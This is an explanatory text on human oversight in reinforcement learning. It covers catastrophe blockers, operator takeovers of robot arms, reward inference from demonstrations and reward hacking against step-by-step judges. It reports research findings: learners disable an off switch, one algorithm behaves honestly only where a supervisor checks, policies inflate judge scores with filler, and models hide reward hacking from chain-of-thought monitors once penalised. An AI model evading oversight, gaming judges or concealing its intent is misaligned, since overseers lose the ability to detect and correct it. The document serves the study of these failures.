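Feedback that arrives after an action comes too late if the action is disastrous. A robot with no prior knowledge learns to avoid stairs only after it has fallen down them and received a penalty. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person check every action before it took effect. If the action would be catastrophic, the person substituted a safe one and the learner received a penalty. They trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the person's recorded decisions. The Blocker then replaced the person and supervised the learner permanently.

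The researchers tested this on three Atari games and defined a particular outcome in each as catastrophic. A person oversaw the first 4.5 hours of play, with the game slowed down.

| Game | Catastrophe | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

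Learners with no oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Learners that received large penalties for catastrophes but were free to act never entirely stopped causing them. In Pong, this was probably because they forgot the penalty. Once a learner had stopped entering the forbidden zone, it had no recent experience of being penalized, and its probability of trying to enter again sometimes rose as high as 0.3.

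Road Runner was harder because a player who dies at the right moment repeats part of the first level, where points are easier to earn than on the second. An early Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the learner found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker failed to prevent these deaths, probably because its training data contained few examples of that position. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels, and the new Blocker cut the death rate by a factor of 20, though not to zero.

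The researchers estimated the cost of human oversight with a simple formula:

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed to train the Blocker

For Pong, this gives 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. That is manageable only because an untrained learner attempts a catastrophe so often. A learner that already avoids the forbidden zone attempts one about once in 100,000 observations, which raises the time to 110 days. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms, watching a learner until it had found every ledge it could fall from would take at least a year. A more careful learner therefore takes longer to supervise in this way, because the Blocker needs examples of what to block. Saunders and colleagues suggested using learners that seek out catastrophes early, while the person is still watching, or calling the person back only when the learner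 reaches unfamiliar situations.

Blocking also works only if the person can prevent the catastrophe at the last moment. In Pong, the mistake that loses a point may come hundreds of frames before the loss, and a person would need considerable skill to recognise it.

### Taking over the controls

Instead of only blocking a bad action, a person can take control and show the robot how to recover. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, built a system called HIL-SERL that trains real robot arms in this way:

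1. A person operates the robot to collect about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure, and the designers train a classifier to tell them apart. The robot earns a reward only when the classifier detects success.
2. The person records 20 to 30 demonstrations.
3. The robot practises. When it gets stuck or heads for trouble, the person takes over with a hand controller for a while, then hands back control.
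4. The program stores the person's corrections with both the demonstrations and the practice data. It stores the robot's own actions only with the practice data.
5. Each training update draws half its examples from each store, so the corrections carry extra weight.

DAgger trains the policy to copy corrections, whereas HIL-SERL learns from them which actions lead to success, so the robot can improve on a clumsy correction. HIL-SERL's tasks included inserting a memory card into a motherboard, assembling an IKEA shelf and fitting a timing belt with two arms. Its policies succeeded in every test, with 100 tests for most tasks. Training usually took 1 to 2.5 hours, but the timing belt took 6.

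Imitation policies succeeded 49.7% of the time on average, and on most tasks they had received the same number of attempts as HIL-SERL and a similar number of corrections. They also averaged 9.6 seconds per attempt, compared with 5.4 for HIL-SERL. HIL-SERL is faster partly because discounting makes a quick success worth more, while imitation policies tend to keep the demonstrator's pace.

The researchers tested the value of corrections on three tasks by replacing them with 200 demonstrations. Success fell to 48% for the memory card and to zero for a car dashboard, but stayed at 100% for flipping an object in a pan. They used no corrections when training a robot to whip a block out of a Jenga tower, because the movement is too fast for a person to intervene usefully.

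The classifier, not the takeovers, defined the goal in these experiments, so anything it could not detect, such as a scratch on the motherboard, would not have affected the reward. In its review of earlier work, *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative that treats the start of each takeover as a negative reward. The robot then learns that it did something wrong even if the person's correction is poor.

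HIL-SERL also needs a skilled operator to watch throughout. When Lin and colleagues tested it on five tasks of their own, the operator controlled the robot for 54% of training steps. Their successor system gives most of this work to software. A scheduler chooses among the robot's policy, a controller that steers the arm back towards a successful demonstration, and a program that carries out a planned sequence of movements for the task. The scheduler has to let the policy control the robot from time to time to measure how much the policy has learned.

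This cut human control to 0.77% of steps and raised average success from 83.7% to 89.7%. But people or software still assisted for 56% of steps, so most of the supervision now came from software suited to the task. When the researchers removed the planned movements, success fell to zero on the two tasks they checked. Human corrections are also helping to fine-tune larger robot models that take images and written instructions, according to *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026).

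### What a learner makes of being overridden

A robot that people can stop might learn to avoid being stopped. Suppose it has the original reward, with no penalty for the vase, and an owner ends the attempt whenever the robot is about to knock the vase over. The short route then returns nothing, and the detour returns 9.41. But if the robot can use one step to lock the owner out of the room, the short route returns 10 × 0.99⁵ = 9.51. A robot that takes the owner into account will therefore lock the door and break the vase, while one that ignores the owner will head straight for the vase and be stopped every time.

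Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that the learning algorithm determines which of these happens. Many algorithms estimate the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next, but they differ in what they assume will come next:

- Q-learning assumes that the learner will take the best available action next. It therefore ignores the possibility of an override.
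- A version of an algorithm called Sarsa uses the action that the policy would choose next. It also ignores overrides, and Langlois and Everitt call it virtual Sarsa.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the action that was actually carried out next, including any override. It learns to avoid situations where overrides reduce its reward.
- Evolution strategies try out whole policies and keep those that earn the most. They can learn any trick that avoids an override.

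The researchers tested all four in a small decision problem. The learner chooses between a simulated task and a real one, and in each it can do the work honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honest work earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in the real task, and exploiting the flaw earns 1 more in either. If the learner chooses the real task, a supervisor first checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the learner receives a reward of −3.

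| Algorithm | Task chosen | Behaviour in simulation | Behaviour in the real task | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit the flaw, but the supervisor aborts | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits the flaw | Would exploit the flaw | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Works honestly | Exploits the flaw | 3 |

All 100 training runs gave these results. Evolution strategies earned the most reward by behaving well only where the supervisor was checking. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low reward, because their failures make the faulty reward obvious.

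Ignoring overrides can also lead to bad behaviour. In another test, a learner could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa, which did not disable their off switch in a separate test, drank the whisky because they treated the random moves as overrides to ignore. The other two algorithms avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch. Designers can sometimes get the right behaviour in both cases by choosing which action to record. If they record the action the learner chose instead of the one carried out, Q-learning treats the whisky's effects as part of the environment and learns to avoid it.

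The same choice may help explain the Road Runner failure. Blocking changed how the game responded to the learner's choices, so the learner could discover which deaths the Blocker missed. HIL-SERL instead records the action carried out during a takeover and values the next step by what the policy would do, as virtual Sarsa does. In theory, this gives the robot no reason to avoid takeovers. But Langlois and Everitt's proofs cover learners that store a separate value for every action in every situation, while HIL-SERL uses neural networks. The proofs also require the learner to keep trying every action in every situation, and a person who blocks every disaster prevents this.

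## Does human behaviour reveal what people want?

Imitation and inverse reinforcement learning treat what people do as evidence of what they want. Some researchers would rather ask people to judge behaviour, because they doubt that actions reveal enough. Researchers disagree about how uncertain a person's wants remain after their actions are observed, and about how badly a system goes wrong when it misunderstands how people choose.

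### What a detour leaves open

The six-step detour shows only that the person's penalty for breaking the vase is above about 0.2. Penalties that fit this choice equally well can lead to opposite behaviour in another room. If the detour there takes 60 steps, going round returns 10 × 0.99⁶⁰ = 5.47, so the robot should go round only if the penalty is above about 4.2. It would therefore break the vase if the penalty were 1 but go round if it were 10.

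Recording the same walk a thousand times would not help. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved which rewards remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data. The answer depends on the kind of evidence:

- A demonstrator who never errs reveals which actions are best in the situations they visit, but not how much worse the alternatives are. Every vase penalty above 0.2 therefore fits.
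- A demonstrator who errs in the way that maximum-entropy inference assumes reveals more, because costly slips are rarer than cheap ones. Potential-based shaping bonuses stay hidden, and so does the way an action's reward splits among its possible outcomes.
- Comparisons between whole trajectories, with the same kind of errors, hide only rewards for things that can never happen and shaping bonuses whose potential is the same at every starting point. If people never err, their comparisons reveal the order of the trajectories but not the size of the gaps.

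Most of this ambiguity is harmless if the robot stays in the same environment, because the remaining rewards lead to the same best behaviour. It causes trouble when the environment changes. Suppose the vase falls half the time when someone squeezes past it, and the average penalty for squeezing past is 2. This average fits a penalty of 4 when the vase falls, 2 whether or not it falls, or 4 when it stays standing. In a room with a wobblier vase that always falls, the penalty for squeezing past would be 4, 2 or 0 respectively.

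Skalse and colleagues proved that if an action has different effects in the new environment, its inferred reward there could be any number. The proof assumes that rewards can depend on an action's outcome, so designers can avoid much of the problem by ruling out odd candidate rewards, such as a penalty for leaving a vase standing. They can also collect evidence in several environments. If the same person walked round the vase in the room with the 60-step detour, the robot would learn that their penalty for breaking it is above 4.2. Most kinds of evidence from a single environment leave similar ambiguities, so evidence from a second room may help more than a second type of feedback.

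### Separating goals from mistakes

These results assume that the designers know how a person's goals lead to actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens if the designers don't know this. They called the rule that turns a reward into behaviour a planner. It includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to work out both the planner and the reward. The table gives five planner-reward pairs that explain why a person walks round the vase.

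| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Chooses the highest return | +10 for delivering the cup, −5 for breaking the vase |
| Chooses the lowest return | −10 for delivering the cup, +5 for breaking the vase |
| Walks round the vase whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | +1 for each action the person in fact takes |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action the person in fact takes |

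The second row reverses both the planner and the reward of the first, and the two reversals cancel. If p is a planner and R is a reward, the reversed planner −p does whatever p would do with the opposite reward, so

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

A robot that accepted the reversed explanation would break the vase and avoid delivering the cup. Watching the person in more rooms can narrow down the vase penalty, but it cannot rule out the reversed explanation, which predicts the same actions in every room.

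Occam's razor is the common rule of preferring the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out an explanation in full. Applying a planner to its reward produces the person's behaviour, so a program for the pair cannot be much shorter than a program for the behaviour alone. The explanations in the last three rows of the table add only a few lines of code to the program for the behaviour, so they are about as simple as any explanation can be. Reversing two signs also takes very little code, so the person's true reward and its opposite are about equally simple.

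They also argued, without proving it, that the sensible explanation is more complicated than those in the last three rows because it has to describe each bias precisely. For example, irrelevant numbers such as the last digits of a social security number affect what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. If the argument is right, a preference for simplicity favours a useless explanation. Even if it is wrong, simplicity cannot distinguish a person who wants to protect vases from one who wants to break them and always fails.

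The length of a program depends on the programming language, so the true planner and reward would be the simplest pair in a language that had a one-character name for them. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this objection, and their proofs cover only languages in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. But designers could not choose a language that favours the true pair unless they already knew which pair was true.

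Most practical methods avoid the problem by assuming that people are roughly rational. This rules out planners that choose the worst option, but not a reward that gives a person a point for each thing they happen to do, since a person with that reward is acting perfectly rationally. Designers therefore also restrict the candidate rewards, for example to combinations of delivered cups and broken vases. Armstrong and Mindermann call such starting points normative assumptions and conclude that inference needs some. They don't think inference is hopeless, because people judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share such assumptions.

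RLHF also has to assume that people usually choose what they prefer, because someone who always picks the clip they like less gives the same answers as someone with the opposite tastes who always picks the clip they like more. This is easier to believe about a choice between two short clips than about a long demonstration, in which people forget things and plan badly, so asking for judgements reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Imitation doesn't need the assumption, because it copies people's goals and mistakes together.

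### When the model of the person is wrong

Any simple model of how people choose will be partly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, studied how these errors affect the inferred reward. They measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they are opposites. For a wide class of models, they proved that a tiny error in the predicted behaviour can lead to a reward close to the opposite of the true one. For example, someone who hardly cares which way they walk might go left 50.1% of the time. An error of 0.2 percentage points in the model would be enough to make the inferred reward favour going right.

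A slightly wrong discount factor can also cause a large error. Suppose the person discounts at 0.98 per step but the designers assume 0.99. The inferred reward could then include a shaping bonus of any size, because at 0.99 the bonus cancels out without affecting behaviour. At 0.98, however, a potential of 1,000 in the second room would leave a bonus of (0.99 − 0.98) × 1,000 = 10 for every step there, as much as the reward for delivering the cup. Wrong assumptions about how actions change the environment cause similar errors.

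These are worst cases, and restricting the candidate rewards makes many of them impossible. Suppose the designers consider only reward functions with a fixed reward for the cup and some penalty for the vase, and the person actually discounts at 0.9. If the person takes a six-step detour, the penalty must be above about 1.5, but the designers conclude only that it is above 0.2. Their conclusion is true but weaker than it could be. If the person takes the short route instead, the designers conclude that the penalty is below 0.2 when it could be as high as 1.5.

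Skalse and Abate suggest such restrictions as a possible way forward, but the true reward has to be among the remaining candidates. Their longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), cites an experimental study in which wrong models of people led to large errors in the inferred reward, and more accurate models reduced them. It also cites an attempt to learn people's biases from data, which ran into significant practical difficulties.

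A robot can also be wrong about which options a person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

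The researchers tested such mistakes in simulated grids containing a goal and patches of lava. A simulated person chose the best route from one list, while the robot assumed they had chosen from a different one. The table shows how much reward the robot lost, on average, compared with a robot that knew the person's list.

| Robot's list | Where the best route appears | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
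| Part of the person's list | Both lists | 0.04 |
| The person's list plus other routes | Both lists | −0.04 |
| Partly overlaps the person's list | Both lists | 0.00 |
| The person's list plus other routes | Robot's list only | 0.23 |
| Partly overlaps the person's list | Robot's list only | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so the high average in the last row comes from a few large losses, the worst of which was 24.7. Such losses can occur when all the person's options are bad. In one example, the person chose the route with slightly less lava, but of the routes on the robot's list, it was the longest and had the most lava. The robot therefore inferred that the person preferred long routes with a lot of lava. Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming that people had more options, since this makes the worst kind of mistake less likely. But they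 drew most of the lists at random, and people's real blind spots may follow a different pattern.

A third possible mistake is to use the wrong value for β, the number that measures how reliably a person picks the best option. With unlimited data, a wrong β only rescales the inferred reward, which doesn't change any choice. The error matters more with limited data, and Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues showed in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that overestimating β is worse than underestimating it. Suppose the true vase penalty is 5 and the person breaks the vase once by accident. Under that penalty, a robot that assumes β = 1 gives the accident a probability of about 0.9%. A robot that assumes β = 10 gives it less than one chance in a billion billion, so it almost rules out the true penalty after a single slip. A robot that assumes too low a β only draws conclusions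 more cautiously.

Ghosal and colleagues estimated β by giving people a known reward to pursue and measuring how well they did. This partly answers Armstrong and Mindermann, because it measures the planner separately from the reward. Someone who protects the vase when asked to is probably not choosing the worst option. But the method depends on people adopting the goal they are given and making the same kinds of mistake when pursuing their own. In simulations, fitting β helped with demonstrators who were short-sighted or who focused on the most intense moments, but not with those who misjudged the chances of good outcomes.

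The same study gives some support to researchers who prefer judgements. Comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when simulated people were erratic, but less informative when they were reliable. Seven real people also took part, using controls that made demonstrations difficult. Fitting β improved what the robot learned from their demonstrations but made little difference to what it learned from their comparisons, which they answered almost perfectly.

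### When the demonstrator is too skilled

Even a demonstrator who makes no mistakes can leave out what the learner needs to know. In Christiano's block-tower example, the expert stacks so well that they never have to choose between a tall tower and a stable one. Suppose the expert's ten-block towers always stand, while a clumsier learner's ten-block towers stand 40% of the time and its five-block towers 90% of the time. If each block in a standing tower is worth 1, the learner does better with the short tower, which averages 4.5 against 4 for the tall one. If a standing ten-block tower is worth 10 and a five-block tower only 2, the tall tower is better, averaging 4 against 1.8. The expert builds the same tower under both rewards, so more demonstrations cannot show which reward is right.

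The expert could instead work within the learner's limits. Christiano thought this might be much harder than doing the task normally, because the expert has to understand what the learner can do. He proposed training a discriminator to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's and using its output to help the expert act more like the learner, but he was not sure this would work. Comparisons are more direct, because people can judge the learner's own attempts, for example by choosing between a short tower and a tall one that may fall.

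### Asking about what the demonstrations missed

A robot can combine the two approaches by learning from demonstrations first, then asking about what they didn't show. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) tried this with a robot that carries a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. Four features matter: how upright the cup is, its height above the table, and its distances from a laptop and from a person. A feature that the demonstrator controls carefully varies little between demonstrations. If a feature varies a lot, the demonstrator either neglected it or didn't care about it.

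In the robot's model, each feature affects the demonstrator's behaviour through the product

attention × importance × amount of the feature

A feature the person paid little attention to therefore looks the same as one they consider unimportant, which is a smaller version of the problem of separating mistakes from goals. To tell the two apart, the robot names the feature it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations. It then relies mainly on the new demonstrations for that feature and on the original ones for the other features.

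Twelve people taught a real robot arm in this way and in two others. The researchers scored the trajectories that each inferred reward ranked highest, on a scale where 1 is the difference between the worst and best trajectories. Scores rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature. They fell by 0.018 when it only asked for more demonstrations, and by 0.016 when it first showed what it had learned.

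The improvement was small and depended on the weighting. When Merker and colleagues weighted all demonstrations equally, scores fell by 0.017 even after the robot named the feature. When they applied the special weighting to all three methods, the differences between the methods were not statistically significant. Naming the feature was useful mainly because it gave the robot good reason to assume people were paying attention to it. The study did not test whether the robot can distinguish neglect from indifference, because the researchers told everyone that all four features mattered.

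Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, later replaced the extra demonstrations with comparisons. Their robot keeps its beliefs about features that people demonstrated well and discards those about the neglected ones. It then chooses the pairs of trajectories that should reduce its uncertainty the most, which tend to differ in the neglected features. It can also tell the person which feature to focus on.

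In simulations of 20 cases, this method beat the standard way of choosing comparisons by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8% after four questions, in a case where the demonstrations did not reflect either a utensil's distance from a person or whether it pointed at them. In a study with 12 people, the targeted questions and the explanations each significantly improved the inferred reward, and they worked best together. Participants rated the physical demand of answering at 3.8 on a standard workload scale, while those in the earlier study rated giving extra demonstrations at 31.7.

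Telling people to focus on one feature also has a drawback. When the simulated demonstrations had neglected a single feature, this instruction helped at first, but performance declined as the robot asked more questions. The answers showed what people wanted for that feature but not how to balance it against the others, the kind of trade-off the block-tower learner needs to learn. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's focus as the robot learns but have not tested this.

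Both methods also need designers to supply a list of possible features. If the vase is not on the list, the robot will never ask about it. In the second study with people, the robot was told in advance which features the demonstrations had neglected. In the simulations it had to infer them, and its mistakes lowered performance until it had enough answers to correct them.

### What would settle the question

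Behaviour alone cannot show what people want, because a reversed planner with a reversed reward would explain any result. Researchers could make that explanation implausible by paying people according to a reward that the robot never sees. One group would demonstrate the task, another would answer comparisons, and a third would do both, all for the same amount of time. The researchers would then test the robots in rooms with different trade-offs, such as the 60-step detour.

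If the robots that learned from demonstrations did as well as the others, behaviour would be enough to show what people want in tasks of this kind. If they did worse, the researchers could collect new demonstrations in a wider range of rooms. An improvement would suggest that the original demonstrations had left the reward function too ambiguous, while a persistent gap would suggest that the model of how people choose was wrong. The researchers should also pay people for something missing from the robot's list of features, to find out whether watching people or asking them is more likely to reveal it.

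Payment cannot reproduce the values people already have, such as how much a family would mind losing an old vase. Researchers could test those values by letting families live with each robot for several weeks and recording how often they correct it. This test would still assume that people correct a robot when it does something they dislike.

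## Do step-by-step judges reduce reward hacking?

Supporters of step-by-step scoring argue that every extra check leaves a system fewer places to cheat. Critics reply that the judge of each step is usually a trained model, which gives a policy another score it can raise without doing better work. The answer depends on what step scores add to a good final score and whether they stay accurate once a policy trains against them.

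### What a final score already contains

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, a learner that sees only the total reward for each attempt can do nearly as well as one that sees the reward for every step. Step labels are expensive, and in those cases they add very little useful information to the final scores.

The learner can work out the step rewards from the totals. Suppose a robot crosses a hall and then a second room, each on the left or the right. Left-left scores 9, left-right scores 4 and right-left scores 7. Going right therefore lowers the score by 2 in the hall and by 5 in the second room, so right-right should score 2, even though the robot has never tried it.

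Jia and colleagues did this with least squares. They chose the step rewards whose sums best matched the recorded totals, then passed them to an ordinary algorithm that needs step rewards. With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting error in any policy's expected total is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

Here n is the number of recorded attempts, H is the number of steps in each, and |R| is the number of candidate reward functions. C measures how well the recordings cover what the new policy does, and is the largest ratio of how often the new policy takes an action in a situation to how often the policy that produced the recordings did.

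Importantly, C concerns single steps rather than complete routes. Suppose the robot walks through 20 rooms in a row, each with two doors into the next, and it chose doors at random during recording. Every door appears in about half of the attempts, so C is at most 2. A cruder analysis would depend on how often any one complete route appears, which is about once in a million attempts.

The theorem needs four conditions:

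- The final score is the sum of the true step rewards.
- Each step's reward depends only on the current situation and action, and the true reward function is among the candidates.
- The recorded attempts cover every action that the new policy might take.
- The designers can afford extra data for long tasks. With C unchanged, the bound allows a task ten times as long to need 1,000 times as many attempts.

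Language models make the coverage condition hard to meet. A model's situation is all the text so far, so once two solutions differ, they can't reach the same situation again the way two routes through the rooms can. Jia and colleagues note that covering single steps then amounts to covering whole attempts. The theorem still holds, but C can be enormous for both kinds of label, so it is little help in predicting which works better in practice.

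The condition on the final score matters most for reward hacking. If the robot's final score counts only the delivery, no one can calculate a penalty for the vase from it. The theorem weakens the case for paying people to label steps merely to speed up learning, but not the case for a judge who notices things that the final score omits.

### Scoring progress instead of prospects

Jia and colleagues also studied step labels that designers derive from outcomes, by letting a model continue from each step many times to estimate the chance of success. They showed that rewarding each step with that chance can favour the wrong plan, while rewarding how much the step changes it (the advantage) cannot.

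Suppose a coding agent can either patch a symptom or trace a fault to its source. After patching the symptom, the current model succeeds 60% of the time, and no next step would improve its chances. After tracing the fault, it succeeds only 10% of the time because it usually gets the next step wrong, but one possible next step always works.

| Plan | Sum of the chances after each step | Sum of the changes, if the starting chance is 30% | True chance of success |
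|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the symptom | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.3 + 0 = 0.3 | 60% |
| Trace the fault, then take the right step | 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 | −0.2 + 0.9 = 0.7 | 100% |

The changes add up to the final chance minus the starting chance, because the intermediate chances cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping. They therefore rank the plans correctly even though the current model is bad at the second one. But they inherit every flaw in the final check. If tampering with a test reliably earns a pass, the first step towards tampering will get a high score.

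### Training against a learned judge

A judge that looks for sound reasoning could catch flaws that the final check misses. In its January 2025 paper on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, however, DeepSeek explained why it had dropped process reward models. It said that general reasoning does not divide neatly into steps and that it is hard to decide whether a step is right. It also said that automatic labels may be poor and that human labels do not scale. DeepSeek thought that a learned judge would inevitably lead to reward hacking, and that retraining it would complicate the process. It still found such judges useful for ranking finished answers, which is how Lightman and colleagues used theirs.

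Ranking puts much less pressure on a judge than training does, because a judge that ranks solutions can only select from those the policy already writes. Training repeatedly changes the policy to write whatever the judge scores highly.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) measured how far step scores can rise in this way without correct reasoning. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on problems from AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, with a process reward model's score as the only reward. They did this with two publicly available process reward models.

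| Judge | How it scores a solution | Judge's score during training | Correct answers | What the policy learned to write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork (1.5 billion parameters) | Score after the last step | Rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 | At most 3–4% | Elaborate but flawed reasoning |
| Qwen (7 billion parameters) | Lowest score of any step | Reached 1.0 within 100 training steps | Fell to 0% | A stock opening sentence with no mathematics |

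A model this small would struggle with AIME problems under any reward, so its low accuracy alone proves little. But a developer who saw only the judge's scores would have thought the model had nearly mastered the problems.

To find out what the Skywork judge was rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the untrained policy, so about 43% of the gain from training came from style. The rest of the gain remained after rewording, but it is not good evidence of sound reasoning either, because accuracy had hardly changed during training.

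An ordinary test of the judge might have missed this. When the researchers reworded existing solutions that no policy had optimised for a judge's score, average scores changed by no more than 0.04. That test used a larger Skywork judge, so the comparison is not exact, but style can seem to have little effect on a judge's scores until a policy starts optimising for them.

The Qwen judge's failure also shows the limits of a common fix for filler. If a solution's reward is the sum of its step scores, a policy can offset a mistake by adding filler steps. Three sound steps at 0.9 each total 2.7, while a wrong step at 0.1 and ten filler steps at 0.9 each total 9.1. PURE, a 2025 training method, uses the lowest step score instead, which would give the first solution 0.9 and the second 0.1.

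The Qwen judge also used the lowest step score, which may have helped it resist one kind of attack. Tiwari and colleagues searched for short strings of text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The best string raised the small Skywork judge's average on unseen solutions from 0.31 to 0.92, but the Qwen judge's average fell slightly. Under reinforcement learning, however, the policy exploited the fact that a solution with no mathematics has no wrong steps. Scoring by the lowest step therefore needs to be combined with a reward for reaching an answer.

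### A step score alongside a final check

Even a final check does not stop a policy from inflating its step scores. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to compare two responses, write a critique and pick the better one. A model that guesses will pick correctly half the time, so a correct pick is weak evidence of a sound critique. Among existing models, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct picks and 44% of a smaller specialised model's came with flawed critiques.

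The researchers therefore added a score for the critique, based on how well its main points matched those in a critique written by a person:

reward = 0 if the pick is wrong, and 1 + λ × critique score if it is right

The critique score is 1 if the model's critique matches the person's closely enough and 0 otherwise, and λ is between 0 and 1. At first the match depended only on how many of the person's points the critique covered, and the model learned to produce as many criticisms as it could. The researchers switched to a measure that also penalizes irrelevant points. Late in long training runs, the critique score still rose while the reward for correct picks fell. The model was repeating the same criticism, and its responses had become extremely long.

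The formula can give a higher reward to a less accurate model if it matches the person's critique more often. With λ at 1, a model that picks correctly 90% of the time and matches the critique in 20% of those cases gets a reward of 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. A model that picks correctly 80% of the time and matches the critique in 90% of those cases gets 0.8 × 1.9 = 1.52. If the matches come from repetition, the second model is worse despite its higher reward. The researchers responded by instructing the model that scored the critiques to check for repeated points.

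With that repair, adding the critique score raised the trained model's average across seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. The average was 62.8% when a critique could earn credit even after a wrong pick, so requiring a correct pick also seems to have helped. For examples with no human critique, Wang and colleagues trained another model to predict the critique score. Its accuracy declined during training if they froze it, but stayed high if they kept retraining it on the policy's latest critiques.

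### When the judge knows the answer

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) found a much larger benefit from step scores in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a single AIME problem that it initially solved in 3.9% of attempts. Rewarding only correct final answers raised the success rate to 10.2%. When an AI judge also gave partial credit for five milestones in the known solution, the rate rose to 92.2%. The model had rarely reached the right answer by chance, so checking only the final answer gave it little to learn from, but it could already produce parts of the solution that the judge could reward.

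This judge had a far easier task than those that Tiwari and colleagues tested. It only had to recognise five results that the researchers had chosen for this problem, whereas a general judge has to decide whether an unfamiliar step is sound. Later milestones also earned exponentially more, so a policy could gain little by stalling or writing fluent filler. The researchers measured success on the same problem they used for training. The experiment therefore shows that accurate step scores can help a model find a solution, but not that they can help it solve new problems or prevent reward hacking.

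Even these step scores could rise without a correct answer. In one version, Clay and colleagues first trained the model to avoid the solution. Its average reward then rose to about 0.6 under the milestone scores, yet it never solved the problem. In a simpler task, they rewarded models for coming close to a particular film quotation. With this reward, a small model that had hardly ever produced the quotation reached a success rate of nearly 50%, compared with 10% under an exact check. But a model that already knew the quotation did better under the exact check, probably because near misses earned too much reward.

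### Penalties on written reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. In it, they sometimes state that they are about to take a shortcut, so it is an obvious place to look for reward hacking. Baker and colleagues (2025) reported in *CoT Monitoring* that OpenAI's agents found more complex and less detectable hacks as the company scaled up training. According to the paper's summary, which Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) quotes in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, a monitor that reads the reasoning can detect misbehaviour far more accurately than one that sees only the actions.

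Penalising a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut can teach it to hide shortcuts rather than stop taking them. Suppose a shortcut earns a reward of 1, honest work earns 0.6 on average, and the penalty is 1. A shortcut the model mentions then earns 0, which is less than honest work, but one it doesn't mention still earns 1. The model therefore gets the most reward by taking shortcuts without mentioning them. Baker and colleagues found that direct pressure on the reasoning can quickly lead agents to hide their intent while they continue to hack.

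Google later reported a similar pattern in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). To estimate how training affects written reasoning, the company analysed an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the course of training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

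If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have increased from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. A monitor that relied on the reasoning would have shown a small improvement even though hacking had increased. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the model's reasoning, its mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline.

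Exposing written reasoning to graders does not always do visible damage. OpenAI found that graders had been able to see the reasoning of several of its models during training, but its analyses showed no clear loss in monitors' ability to read it. The company could not rule out harder-to-measure effects, and expects that enough pressure would do harm. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* and noted that Anthropic had made the same kind of mistake.

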